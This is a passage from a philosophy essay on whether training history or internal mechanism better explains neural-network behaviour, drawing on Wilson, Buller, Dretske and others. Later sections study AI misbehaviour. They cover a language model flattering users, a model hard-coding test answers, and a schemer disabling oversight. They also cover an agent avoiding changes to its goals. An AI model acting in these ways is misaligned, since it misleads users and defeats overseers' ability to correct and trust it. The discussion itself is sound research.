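A different problem with M1 is that it hardly describes a mechanism. The mechanist philosophers discussed in Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) hold that biological explanations must describe the parts inside a system. They reject what she calls a global model, a single rule that relates the whole system's inputs to its outputs. "Outputs 'right' for almost any image" is such a rule. But requiring an explanation to describe a system's parts does not determine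 how far inside the system it should go, and Franklin-Hall argues that an enormous range of models of the same system would satisfy the mechanists' core conditions.

In her work on causal economy, she divides this into the problem of where to stop and the problem of how to divide the system into parts. Her example is the Hermann grid, a pattern of black squares on white in which people see grey smudges where the white lines cross. The textbook explanation is that light-sensitive cells inhibit the signals of neighbouring nerve cells, and that this inhibition is strongest at the crossings. This explanation treats each cell as a black box, but it could have treated groups of cells that way instead. Explaining a neural network involves the same choice of whether to treat single units, groups of units or whole layers as black boxes.

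Franklin-Hall's own proposal is that a complete explanation should cite the causes that best balance being abstract with having made the event more robust. This single standard would combine something like appropriateness and causal depth. Wilson's criteria have the advantage of being separate, so we can tell which of the two an explanation lacks.

### One answer at three levels

Suppose a user tells a language model that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks whether that is right. The model answers "Yes", but it would have answered "No" if the user had asked without stating an opinion. We can describe what the model did in at least three ways, and a different explanation suits each.

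**The probability of a token.** A *token* is a word or piece of a word, and a language model calculates a probability for each possible next one. If we ignore all tokens except "Yes" and "No", and write z for the score that the network gives each, then

P(Yes) = e^z(Yes) / (e^z(Yes) + e^z(No))

When the score for "Yes" is higher by 1.39, its probability is 0.80. When the gap is 1.49, the probability is 0.82. The right explanation of why the probability was 0.80 and not 0.82 is the network's long calculation, which depends on the weights and the exact text of the conversation. The training recipe is too general to explain the difference, since a different seed would probably have given a slightly different probability.

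If the behaviour to be explained is an answer that agrees with the user, then "Yes", "That's right" and "Correct" count as the same behaviour, and the difference between 0.80 and 0.82 no longer matters. A matching explanation is that the network registered the user's opinion and raised the scores of answers that agreed with it. If so, reversing the opinion would have reversed the answer. The list of weights is now too detailed. "People who rated its answers in training preferred agreement" is too general if the same model corrects other users, because it does not explain why the model agreed on this occasion.

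Flattery of users in general covers many conversations, including those in which the model praises weak essays or abandons correct answers when users object. If raters gave higher scores to answers that pleased them, then the reward history is at the same level as the behaviour, since both concern pleasing people across many topics. The model's calculation in a single conversation is far too specific to explain this general behaviour.

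A narrow explanation could also match the general pattern. Researchers might find one internal component that makes the model favour pleasing answers of every kind. If they instead found separate components for praise, agreement and giving way, they could list them, and a list is an acceptable answer to a general question. But the list would not explain why one network had all three, whereas a common history of reward might. So whether the wide explanation is the better match for a broad description of behaviour depends partly on how the network is organised.

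When the description of the behaviour changes, so does the alternative it is contrasted with. *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations* describes a vervet monkey that sees a snake and gives an alarm call, after which another vervet climbs a tree. Different explanations of the climb cite different parts of this sequence, and a common account is that each contrasts the climb with a different alternative. For the language model, the alternatives are a slightly different probability, a correction of the user, and a generally candid model. Someone comparing a wide and a narrow explanation has to keep both the description and the alternative fixed, or the two explanations will answer different questions.

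Potochnik argues in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived* that explanations at different levels offer different types of generality, which suit different circumstances. Moving to a higher level therefore does not always make an explanation more general. An explanation that cites a network's reward history might apply to many networks from one laboratory, while one that cites how the network registers opinions might apply to networks with quite different histories.

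### What internal features are about

The explanation of the single answer cited a state that registers "the user's opinion". As with a "coin detector", the state is inside the network, but its label refers to something outside it.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, show why the network alone may not determine what its states are about. In their story, a bank rejects Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram of the network, with its ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 weighted connections, but she cannot find the answer there. The bank then explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases scored by human credit assessors, adjusting it until its outputs came close to those scores. With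 other training data, the same program might have learned to estimate people's political affiliation.

Cappelen and Dever propose that we should explain the content of AI systems' states by external facts, though they think existing theories of this kind are too closely modelled on human beings. They start from the thought that SmartCredit's outputs concern credit risk because of its causal history. This is a good answer to Lucie's question about meaning, but it does not explain why she got 550 rather than 700, which is what she complains about. To explain her score, the bank has to turn to her data and the calculation. Training history can therefore be at the right level for explaining what an output means but not why the network produced it.

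Egan agrees that researchers ascribe wide contents to computational states, but denies that the contents determine what kind of states they are. Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision. The structures Marr calls edges sometimes correspond to changes in depth and sometimes to changes in surface orientation, illumination or reflectance, and he interprets them as representing this whole group. Other structures, called zero-crossings, correspond to nothing simple in the scene, and Marr interprets them as representing discontinuities in the image, which is a narrow content. Egan concludes that theorists choose the content that helps explain the ability they are interested in.

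Egan supports this with a thought experiment. One component of a visual system calculates depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. A physically identical component in another creature's auditory system calculates a property of sounds. If someone swapped them, neither creature would behave differently, because both components compute the same mathematical function. Egan therefore counts them as the same mechanism, interpreted differently in each system. She also argues that classifying mechanisms narrowly gives a theory's generalisations greater scope, which is an advantage if other things are equal.

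*Marr's Three Levels* points the other way, noting that a part's functional properties depend on its context. Identical stretches of DNA can be different genes at different places in the genome. Likewise, the same pattern of activity in a network could make the model agree or disagree, depending on what later layers do with it. This is a reason to include the rest of the network when describing a part's role, but not yet a reason to include the outside world. Egan treats "narrow" as a matter of degree, so a classification can depend on a part's place inside a system and still be narrower than one that depends on the system's history.

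It remains disputed whether the two identical CoinRun networks represent the same thing, given that one was rewarded for touching the coin and the other for reaching the wall. If reward history fixes content, the same internal activity might represent the coin in one network and the wall in the other. On Egan's view, both networks are in the same computational state, whichever label the researchers choose. Her view fits the causal claim better, because the activity has the same effect on which button each network presses. Cappelen and Dever's approach fits the question of whether either network has made a mistake about the coin, since a mistake requires a fact about what the state was supposed to represent.

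How an explanation labels an internal cause matters more to its theoretical appropriateness than Egan's causal point might suggest. "The model agreed because it registered the user's opinion" matches the behaviour well. "The model answered 'Yes' because activity in a certain group of units raised that token's score" may describe the same internal cause, but it no longer connects that cause to agreement. Egan accepts this, since on her account a formal description of a visual system explains how the system detects depth only once someone interprets its states as representing depth in the surroundings. A narrow explanation can therefore cite only internal causes and still depend on facts about the environment to match the behaviour.

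Facts about a network's environment can change while its mechanism stays the same. In the original CoinRun levels, a feature that responded to the wall would have been active whenever the coin was close by, and researchers could easily have labelled it a coin detector. Moving the coin would show that the label was wrong without changing how the feature made the agent run to the right.

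## Wilson's argument for wide explanations and its critics

Wilson's argument against individualism has two premises and a conclusion. In the summary of his 1995 chapter, Wilson puts it roughly like this:

1. Other things being equal, we should prefer causal explanations that are causally deeper and more theoretically appropriate.
2. When other things are equal, wide psychological explanations of behaviour are sometimes deeper and more appropriate than their narrow rivals.
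3. In at least some cases, therefore, we should reject the narrow explanation in favour of the wide one.

Wilson needs wide explanations to be better only sometimes, because individualism is a rule about every psychological explanation, and a single wide explanation that is better than its narrow alternative would refute it. But this premise doesn't establish which explanation is better in any particular case. Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to examine the CoinRun agent before concluding that its training explains its run to the right better than its mechanism does.

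The condition that other things be equal also matters. Suppose the training recipe is the deeper cause of an agent's behaviour, but the laboratory has lost its records and is guessing at the reward rule, while its researchers have tested the mechanism directly. The narrow explanation then has much better evidence, so Wilson's premises no longer determine which explanation to prefer. They also don't cover cases where the wide explanation is deeper but the narrow one is more appropriate.

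The conclusion is also slightly stronger than the premises support, since preferring one of two true explanations is no reason to reject the other. Wilson could drop the word "reject", though, because a rule that forbids psychologists to give the wide explanation is a bad one if that explanation is sometimes better.

Wilson also argues against eliminative materialism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist and that neuroscience will replace talk of them. He thinks eliminativists and individualists both assume that a thing's intrinsic physical properties come first in scientific explanation.

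### Evolution as a model

Buller (1997), in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology*, sets out the reasoning that makes individualism attractive. On this reasoning, a person's environment can affect their behaviour only by affecting their internal states, and the same conditions can affect two people differently, depending on their existing internal states. The individualist concludes that internal states explain behaviour.

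Causal depth is relevant to the part of this reasoning that says the same conditions affect people differently. When that is true, citing the environment gives a shallow explanation, but sometimes an environment would have led to the same behaviour through any of several internal states. Which happens more often is an empirical matter. The rest of the reasoning relies on the idea that causes act locally, and Wilson criticises an intuition of this kind in his dissertation, *Individualism, Psychological Explanation, and Mental Representation*.

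Wilson uses evolutionary explanations as his model of a respectable wide explanation. In a passage that Buller quotes, Wilson says they typically cite "the pressures of selection causally responsible for the existence of a given behavior". These pressures do not supervene on anything inside the organism.

Gazelles, for instance, often leap stiffly into the air when they spot a predator, which biologists call stotting. A narrow explanation traces the signal from the eye to the leg muscles. An evolutionary explanation is that gazelles that stotted in the past survived more often and left more offspring. Wilson's criteria seem to favour the evolutionary explanation. Gazelles with somewhat different nerves might well have evolved to stot too under the same evolutionary pressures, and "Why do gazelles stot?" is a question about gazelles and predators rather than nerve cells.

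Wilson's later survey, *Recent Work in Individualism in the Social, Behavioral and Biological Sciences* (2004), gives the example of a wing. Two wing-shaped structures could be physically identical today, but only the one from a lineage in which natural selection favoured flying is an adaptation for flight. Wilson compares this to money. A piece of paper printed by a neighbour could be physically identical to a dollar bill, but it would not be one because the treasury did not produce it.

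The wing example shows that biologists classify some things by their history, but not that the history explains what the structure does, since both structures would work equally well in the same air. The gazelle is therefore the more useful example for a dispute about causes.

Wilson's second premise, however, is about psychology, and he uses evolution only to show how a wide explanation could be deep and appropriate. The wide explanations he wants to defend include those that cite what a person's beliefs are about, and these might succeed even if the evolutionary model failed. The evolutionary model matters more for neural networks, because a training history is a past cause, like natural selection.

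### Selection and individual traits

Buller's main objection is that natural selection does not cause the traits of any individual. He divides evolution into two processes that repeat in every generation. In the first, organisms reproduce and their offspring develop, producing individuals whose heritable traits vary. In the second, which is selection, the environment winnows these individuals. Selection changes how common various genes are, and so how common the corresponding traits will be in the next generation.

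Suppose a population has 50 green lizards and 50 brown ones, and birds eat 40 of the brown ones. The birds have caused the proportion of green lizards to rise from 50% to about 83% (50 out of 60). But each green lizard is green because of the genes it inherited and how it developed, and it would have been just as green without the birds.

Evolutionary psychologists talk about explaining the "existence" of a behaviour. Buller takes this to mean reconstructing the series of modifications that led from older traits to the present behaviour. Mutation typically caused each modification, and selection preserved it.

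Buller accepts that selection causally explains changes in frequency, and that such explanations are wide. But he argues that individualism is a rule about explaining why a particular individual behaves as it does at a particular time, and was never meant to cover changes in frequency. The dispute is therefore largely about what is being explained. Selection may help to explain why most gazelles stot, but that is a different question from why a particular gazelle stotted on a particular occasion.

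Theoretical appropriateness would make the same distinction, because a cause that acts on populations suits a question about populations. But the example still doesn't support Wilson's second premise, which requires a competing narrow explanation. A diagram of one gazelle's nerves is not a serious answer to why stotting became common, so the evolutionary explanation has no narrow competitor on that question.

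### Neander on cumulative selection

The lizard example makes Buller's objection look easier to defend than it is, because some of the lizards were green from the start. Complicated traits build up over many steps, and the philosopher Karen Neander argued in 1995 that in such cases selection helps to cause the traits of individuals.

Buller presents her argument with an imaginary species in which every organism has a single parent and a single copy of each gene. Its ancestors had the gene sequence (A1, B1, C1). First A1 mutated to A2, and selection favoured the new sequence so strongly that it spread to the whole population. Then B1 mutated to B2, and (A2, B2, C1) spread in the same way. Finally an organism called Z was born with a mutation from C1 to C2, giving it the sequence (A2, B2, C2). This sequence produces a trait, T, that every member of the species alive today has, including an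 organism called S.

S has T because it inherited (A2, B2, C2) through a line of ancestors that goes back to Z. Z had that sequence because C1 mutated to C2. Neander argues that one mutation was enough only because selection had already spread A2 and B2 throughout the population. If (A2, B1, C1) had been the only sequence available, Z would have needed two mutations at once.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose that 1,000 organisms are born in each generation, and that any given mutation happens independently in one birth out of 10,000. The expected number of new organisms with the full sequence in each generation is then:

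If every parent has (A2, B2, C1): 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

If every parent has (A2, B1, C1): 1,000 × (1/10,000)² = 0.00001

The full sequence would appear about once in ten generations in the first population and about once in 100,000 generations in the second. If anything that raises the probability of an outcome is a cause of it, selection appears to be a cause of S's having T.

Buller replies that selection made it more likely that some organism would have the full sequence, but not that Z would. Since Z's parent had (A2, B2, C1), Z's chance was 1 in 10,000, and it would have been the same even if every other organism still had B1. Neander would answer that selection was also a cause of the parent's having B2. Buller then repeats the argument for the parent. Selection would be a cause of S's having T only if it had made the full sequence more likely in S's own line of descent, rather than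 somewhere in the population.

Buller's reply works if we keep Z's parent fixed. We could instead ask about the next organism born, whichever parent it has. If only 1% of parents have (A2, B2, C1) and the rest have (A2, B1, C1), its chance of having the full sequence is roughly 1 in a million. If all parents have (A2, B2, C1), the chance is 1 in 10,000, and selection is what spread that combination through the population.

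So Neander and Buller disagree partly about which alternatives are relevant, and judgements of causal depth also depend on which alternatives we count as relevant. Buller's choice to hold the parent fixed has some merit when the question is about Z in particular, since an organism with a different parent would arguably not be Z. But it is hard to see why the parent should stay fixed when the question is why organisms like S have T.

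### Mechanisms and structuring causes

Buller also denies that natural selection selects behaviours. Selection works only on traits that offspring can inherit, and a gazelle inherits the disposition to stot when it sees a predator. A gazelle that never sees a predator never stots, but it has still inherited the disposition. A disposition depends on some mechanism, such as the nerves that connect the sight of a predator to the leap, so Buller concludes that selection selects mechanisms. He cites the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who regard "selecting for behaviours" as a convenient but misleading shorthand.

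On its own, this would hardly damage Wilson's position. If selection produced the mechanism, and the mechanism produced the leap, then selection would still be a distant cause of the leap. Buller's third objection is meant to rule this out. The gazelle's nerves are traits of the gazelle, so if selection doesn't cause an individual's traits, it didn't cause the nerves and is not even a distant cause of what the gazelle does.

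The three objections all depend on the claim that selection does not cause individual traits. Someone who rejects that claim, as Neander does, can agree that selection works on mechanisms and still count it as a distant cause of behaviour.

Wilson had suggested that evolutionary psychology might identify what Fred Dretske calls *structuring causes*, which set up a system so that a given trigger produces a given behaviour. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, but an electrician's earlier wiring is the reason that pressing it produces a ring rather than a flash of light. On Wilson's suggestion, natural selection would play a role something like the electrician's.

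Buller answers that being wired to leap at the sight of a predator is a trait of the individual gazelle. The gazelle's development wired it that way, so its development is the structuring cause. He adds that Dretske himself reached the same conclusion about selection. The comparison with the electrician does seem to fail, because the electrician worked on this particular doorbell, while selection took place among the gazelle's ancestors and their rivals.

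Buller doesn't dispute Wilson's first premise, that deeper and more appropriate explanations are preferable. He attacks the main example behind the second premise, arguing that a selective history isn't a cause of a leap at all, and so can't be a deeper cause than the nerves are. He doesn't claim to have vindicated individualism. He thinks psychology is a mixture of research programmes with different aims, so showing that one is individualistic leaves open whether the others are. Wilson's second premise needs only one good case from anywhere in psychology, so it could be true even if all of Buller's objections succeed.

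### What the chameleon's mechanism is for

Natural selection might matter to psychology even if it causes no individual's behaviour, because it might determine what a mechanism is for, and so what kind of mechanism it is. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argues for a view of this sort, and her standard example is a chameleon.

Millikan holds that the function of a biological part is an effect that earlier parts of the same type had and that caused that type to spread. The chameleon's colour-changing mechanism moves pigment in the skin, which makes the chameleon match its background, so that it is almost invisible and predators don't catch it. Only the escape from predators explains why selection favoured the mechanism. Millikan therefore counts avoiding predators as its function, and the earlier effects as functions only because they lead to that one. Since none of this works without a suitable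 background and a predator to fool, she concludes that we cannot say what the mechanism is without describing its environment.

Buller accepts her general account of functions, including the role of history, but denies that it gives this result. He argues that the mechanism's only function is to move pigment in response to the light that reaches the skin.

He first observes that functions do not automatically pass along a chain. In a car, the alternator's function is to keep the battery charged, and the battery's function is to turn the starter motor. But turning the starter motor is not a function of the alternator, which doesn't run until the car has started.

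To find out where a component's function stops, Buller looks at repairs. If a car stalls because its distributor is faulty, a mechanic has no reason to fix the carburettor, which is still vaporising petrol as it should. Buller's rule is that a component's function is the effect it produces in every possible breakdown of the larger system in which the component itself needs no repair. Applied to the chameleon, the rule gives these results:

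| What goes wrong | What would put it right | Does the mechanism need repair? |
|---|---|---|
| The chameleon changes colour, but there is no predator to avoid | Bringing in a predator | No |
| Something covers a patch of skin, which turns pale and no longer matches the background | Uncovering the skin | No |
| Light reaches the skin, but the pigment does not move to match it | Operating on the chameleon | Yes |

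Whenever the chameleon's mechanism is in working order, it distributes pigment according to the light that reaches the skin. It does this even when there is no predator to avoid, and even when something covers the skin so that the pigment doesn't match the background.

Buller supports this with the idea that a mechanism *controls for* a later effect only if it first brings about the conditions that effect requires, or operates only when those conditions hold. His example is a video recorder that turns its spindle only when a cassette is inside, and so controls for turning the cassette's sprocket. But it keeps turning the sprocket when the tape has snapped, so it does not control for rewinding the tape. The chameleon's mechanism operates whether or not a predator is near, and even under a covering that hides the background, so it controls only for the distribution of pigment.

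A defender of Millikan could object that a colour change does the chameleon no good unless it fools a predator. Buller thinks the benefit should instead be judged across all the colour changes together. An investor who copies everything a rich man buys can judge the strategy by its total return, without ever learning which purchases made money. Selection likewise favours chameleons that change colour as a general strategy if they do better overall than chameleons with some other strategy, however many of the changes achieve nothing. A mechanism that first had to detect predators would take more resources to build and, Buller claims, would protect the chameleon no better.

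He also imagines chameleons with the same anatomy but no predators, whose prey comes close only when it cannot see them. Their colour change helps them eat rather than avoid being eaten. Buller says the mechanism has the same function in both populations, and only the function of the behaviour differs. On his account, to state the behaviour's function is just to state why selection favoured the mechanism.

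The argument gives a more surprising result for a real organism, a type of aquatic bacterium that oxygen kills. Each bacterium contains a chain of about twenty magnetic particles. In the Northern Hemisphere the chain points north and downwards, so the bacterium swims down to water without oxygen. Millikan holds that the chain represents the direction of oxygen-free water. But a northern bacterium in the Southern Hemisphere swims upwards and dies, and a bar magnet held overhead can misdirect one in the Northern Hemisphere. The chain isn't faulty in either case, so Buller says its function is to turn the bacterium towards the strongest magnetic attraction at the surface of its cell.

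### How narrow the functions are

Buller defines individualism by supervenience, but his argument about functions uses an easier test. He counts a function as narrow if we can describe its output without mentioning how that output fits into the environment. Moving pigment passes this test. But Buller also keeps Millikan's view that a part gets its function from its history of selection. If a perfect duplicate of a chameleon came about by chance, it would move pigment in the same way, but its mechanism would have no function because it would have no history of selection. So *having the function* of moving pigment does not supervene on what is inside the chameleon, even if *moving pigment* does.

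Buller's repair rule also depends on the environment. We need to know what counts as a breakdown before we can ask what to repair, and Buller settles this by starting from the largest system, the one whose effect is to increase the animal's fitness, and working inwards. That system includes every feature of the surroundings that matters to fitness. So his argument shows that the mechanism's job can be described narrowly, and perhaps that this is the best description, but not that the mechanism would have had that job whatever its past.

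An individualist could respond by giving up functions and describing only what the mechanism can do. Wilson anticipates this response in his 2004 survey with the category of "narrow wings", which covers wings and any structures exactly like them except for their history. He admits that the category has some appeal, because a wing and its duplicate would have the same effects in the same surroundings. The category seems to be enough for predicting what a wing will do next, but it doesn't help biologists determine whether a structure is an adaptation.

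Buller's appeal to control faces a separate difficulty. Wilson (1999) claims in *The Individual in Biology and Psychology* that a creature can control its behaviour from within and still have abilities that extend beyond its body. Writing and other symbols let people keep part of what they are thinking about outside their heads. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper decides on every step, but may be unable to multiply them without the paper.

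Wilson finds a parallel in Richard Dawkins's *extended phenotype*, the idea that an organism's traits can include things outside its body, such as a spider's web or a beaver's dam. Dawkins sees no good reason to count the shell that other crabs grow as a trait but not the shell that a hermit crab finds. Wilson infers that to understand such traits, biologists must study the organism and its surroundings as one system.

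An individualist might accept this and treat the spider and its web as a single larger individual, so that the relation between them becomes internal. Wilson objects that scientists cannot make up what counts as an individual, and that the larger system may itself have important relations to things outside it.

These examples support wide explanations that cite present circumstances. They give less support to explanations that cite the past, because a web holds up a spider today regardless of how webs evolved. They are also compatible with most of what Buller says about the chameleon, since a component's function can lie entirely within the animal's body even when the animal's ability extends into its environment.

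### Hardcastle's narrow content

Hardcastle (1997), in *[Explanation] Is Explanation Better*, accepts Wilson's criteria for the sake of the comparison and claims that explanations using a certain kind of narrow content satisfy them better than any wide explanation of the same event. Hardcastle proposes that this content allows enough reference to the environment to meet any challenge from defenders of wide explanations, and claims that most psychologists already work with content of this kind.

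Rex and his twin T-Rex, with their water and twater, show one way a narrow content might refer to the environment. Suppose we describe both twins' thoughts as being about *the clear, drinkable liquid that fills the lakes*. This description mentions the environment but is equally true of both twins, so it respects supervenience. It also explains why each of them walks to a lake when thirsty.

By Wilson's own standard, this explanation looks deeper than one that cites thoughts about water. Rex would have walked to the lake even if it had contained twater, provided he couldn't tell the difference, so his behaviour did not depend on the liquid's chemistry. The explanation also seems to be at the right level, since "he walked to the lake for a drink" does not mention chemistry either. If Hardcastle's contents work like this, they threaten the second premise seriously, and more directly than Buller's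 objections do, because they challenge wide explanations in psychology itself.

Still, the claim to do better than *any* wide explanation is very strong, and Wilson needs only one exception. The hypothetical set of 100 CoinRun agents suggests where to look for one. A narrow content might describe what M1 and M2 have in common in terms of walls and coins, and that could well be the best explanation of why one agent ran past the coin on one occasion. But it would still leave out how often other seeds lead to the same behaviour. Hardcastle's claim is about explanations of the same event, and it is much more plausible for single events than for patterns across seeds.

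If narrow content may refer to the environment whenever an explanation requires it, individualism no longer rules anything out. Wilson (2000) makes a related complaint in *Some problems for alternative individualism*, where he argues that D. M. Walsh's position leaves out an important part of what separates individualists from their opponents.

A theorist of narrow content can use a description only if it fits both of two duplicates. "The clear liquid that fills the lakes" is acceptable because it fits both twins. "The thing that the laboratory rewarded" is not, because it can pick out the coin for one network and the wall for another with identical weights. The theorist can therefore refer to the layout of the game, but not to the rule that awarded the points.

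### How much of the argument survives

The first premise still stands, but only because neither critic set out to attack it. The second premise loses some of its support. Natural selection is a doubtful example of a deep cause of an individual's behaviour, and so is wide content wherever a narrow content would have predicted the same behaviour in more circumstances. Wilson's best remaining cases are those where the behaviour would have come about through any of several internal states and the external cause acted on the individual whose behaviour we want to explain.

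One such case would refute individualism as a general rule, but it would not establish a general rule in favour of wide explanations, and Wilson does not want one. In the 2004 survey he describes opponents of individualism as inclined to a pluralism that allows for what a thing can do as well as its history and its relations to other things. Anyone who prefers a wide explanation of a particular behaviour therefore has to defend it for that behaviour and show that the history it cites helped cause what this individual did.

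Buller allows for explanations of this kind, because he defends narrow functions only for mechanisms that natural selection has fixed in a species. Some theories, such as Gerald Edelman's "neural Darwinism", hold that a selection process among neurons fixes many brain mechanisms during a person's lifetime. Buller accepts that the functions of these mechanisms may always require a wide description. Training is similar to this process in that it takes place within the history of a single network.

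## Training and reward as causes of behaviour

Training alters the network whose behaviour we later want to explain, as the arithmetic of a single update shows. Suppose a network chooses between two buttons, "left" and "right". It scores each button and turns the scores into probabilities with the same formula that a language model uses for "Yes" and "No". Both scores start at 0, so each button has a probability of 0.5. The network picks at random, presses "right", and earns a reward of 1.

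*Policy-gradient* methods, a common family of training methods, then change the weights by this rule:

change in weights = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action a that it took in situation s. The reward is r, and α is the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) gives the direction in which to shift the weights to raise that probability fastest. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely, and a larger reward increases its probability more.

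To keep the arithmetic short, we can treat the two scores as if they were the weights. The gradient is then 1 − P(right) for the score of "right" and −P(left) for the score of "left". With a learning rate of 1, the update is:

Score for "right": 0 + 1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

Score for "left": 0 + 1 × 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5

P(right) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.73

If the network presses "right" and earns 1 again, each score moves by only 0.27, and the probability of pressing "right" rises to about 0.82. If pressing "left" earns no reward, the scores stay the same because r is 0.

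Chance also affects what a network learns. If both buttons earned 1, the reward rule would favour neither, but a network that happened to press "right" first would move to 0.73 and one that happened to press "left" first would move to 0.27. Practical methods usually weaken this effect by subtracting a typical reward from r, but such random choices are one reason different seeds lead to different networks.

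In a real network, the scores depend on weights that also process every other picture. An update after one success therefore changes what the network does in other levels, in ways that depend on what it already computes. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) compares this to someone who already runs away from wolves and, after a fright from a bear, can learn to run away from large furry animals in general.

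The reward affects the network's behaviour only through the weight update. If the laboratory freezes the weights and goes on calculating rewards, the probability of "right" will not change. A language model might respond if someone typed "You scored 1" into its input, but it would be responding to the text rather than to the reward.

### Reinforcement and goals

"The agent ran right because of the reward" is ambiguous. It can mean that past rewards strengthened running right, which is a wide explanation that cites a past cause. It can also mean that the agent runs right in order to get reward, which is a claim about its present aims and therefore about its mechanism. A network could have been rewarded many times without having this aim.

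Turner argues that reward usually won't be the main aim of agents trained with reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens whatever computations led to the rubbish going into the bin. Turner says that even if the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it has no reason to seize the button, because training has never strengthened thoughts about getting the button pressed.

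One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and reaching red objects. The CoinRun levels have this structure, with the wall in place of the red object.

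In the comments on the post, one critic argues that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour reward-seeking over time. Steven Byrnes replies that reward and task completion may coincide in the early examples, so an agent could come to want to complete the task. He adds that a capable agent might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Paul Christiano objects that this requires reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden points out that the condition fails for an AI trained on people's ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by working out which action would get the highest rating.

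Christiano and Finnveden seem right that small mismatches matter when training is long and the agent can detect them. But Byrnes also points out that other pressures in training can favour a policy that earns slightly less reward, so a mismatch does not guarantee that training will produce a reward-seeker. Turner has since said that the post applies only to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. He also withdrew an earlier claim that reward always strengthens the computations that preceded it, and now says only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

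Everyone in this dispute accepts that rewards caused the behaviour by changing the weights. They disagree about which mechanism those changes produce. The CoinRun agents don't settle the matter. An agent that runs past the coin passes up the only thing that would earn a reward, which suggests that it doesn't aim at reward. However, it might be seeking reward and wrongly expect to find it at the wall.

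The behavioural selection model, proposed in late 2025, treats the possible aims as competing hypotheses. As *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, the model looks for the "cognitive patterns" whose actions during training do most to keep those same patterns in control of the AI at deployment. There are three prominent candidates:

- *Fitness-seekers* want influence over deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads directly to it, such as reward.
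- *Schemers* want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- *Kludges* want a collection of things that went with reward in training, such as agreeing with the user.

In their ideal forms, all three patterns lead to the same behaviour in training. Suppose a model passes a programming test by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Any of the three patterns would have led it to cheat this way, because training rewarded it. By Wilson's standard of causal depth, the reward is therefore a deeper cause of the cheating than whichever pattern the model has.

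After training, the patterns can lead to very different behaviour. A schemer might try to disable oversight, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue such an unfamiliar strategy competently. The reward history is compatible with both behaviours, so it can't explain why an AI did one rather than the other. According to the clarification, the model also omits the effect of an AI's own reflection on its aims, though such reflection might turn out to be their dominant cause.

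### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes helps explain how a reward from months ago and a picture on the screen can both cause the same run to the right. The picture triggers the run, and the reward helped shape the network so that the picture would have that effect. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

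For a trained network, the parts are as follows:

| Item | Its part in a particular response |
|---|---|
| The prompt or picture | Triggering cause |
| The weights | The structure through which the trigger has its effect |
| The training history | Structuring cause |

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, takes the structuring cause of a thermostat's behaviour to be the past movements of the person who installed it. By analogy, the structuring cause of a network's behaviour would be its training rather than its weights. The mouse example might suggest that the weights are a structuring cause too, since they resemble programming, but Ludwig's usage is more helpful here. If the term covered both the weights and the training, it would no longer distinguish the narrow explanation from the wide one.

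Whether something is a trigger or a structuring cause also depends on the effect in question. Ludwig points out that connecting a thermostat to a heater itself triggers something, the thermostat's being connected. Likewise, a reward during training triggers an update and is a structuring cause of what the network does months later. A developer's standing instructions to a language model are another mixed case, because they reach the model as part of the prompt but can also determine whether it answers or refuses a user's later question.

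Reward is Dretske's main example of how structuring works in animals. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, describe a rat in a box with a light and a lever, where pressing the lever brings food only while the light is on. Some state inside the rat already occurs whenever the light is on. At first this state has no effect on the rat's paw, but after enough rewards it makes the rat press the lever. The state gained this control because it *indicated* the light, which for Dretske means it was reliably correlated with the light.

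A state can indicate more than one thing. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin was always at the right-hand wall, so any internal state that indicated the coin also indicated the wall. The rewards explain why such a state came to control the "right" button, but not whether it will indicate the coin or the wall in levels where the two are apart.

Ludwig rejects Dretske's further claim that a belief explains behaviour by being part of a structuring cause. He argues that we could explain the actions of someone who came into existence five minutes ago by their reasons, even though they have no learning history. He also objects that, on Dretske's account, a state comes to *represent* the light only once it has gained control of the paw because it indicated the light. The state's meaning therefore can't explain how it gained that control.

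Both objections are strong, but they concern beliefs and meaning. The example of the five-minute-old person shows that people can explain an action without citing a past, but this doesn't rule out the past as a cause in other cases. The problem of order helps to separate causal history from meaning, since the rat formed its new habit because the state occurred with the light when the food arrived. A wide explanation of a network can likewise cite correlations that held during training without claiming that any state in the network represents reward, coins or walls.

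### The screening-off argument

Individualists can accept that training is a structuring cause and still deny that it explains behaviour. Buller sets out the reason, which is that outside conditions affect behaviour only through internal states. If the internal states account for the whole effect, mentioning the outside conditions adds no information.

For a network with frozen weights, this is a claim about probabilities:

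P(behaviour | weights, input, history) = P(behaviour | weights, input)

The vertical bar means "given". The weights and the input *screen off* the history, which means that once we know them, learning the history doesn't change the probability of any behaviour.

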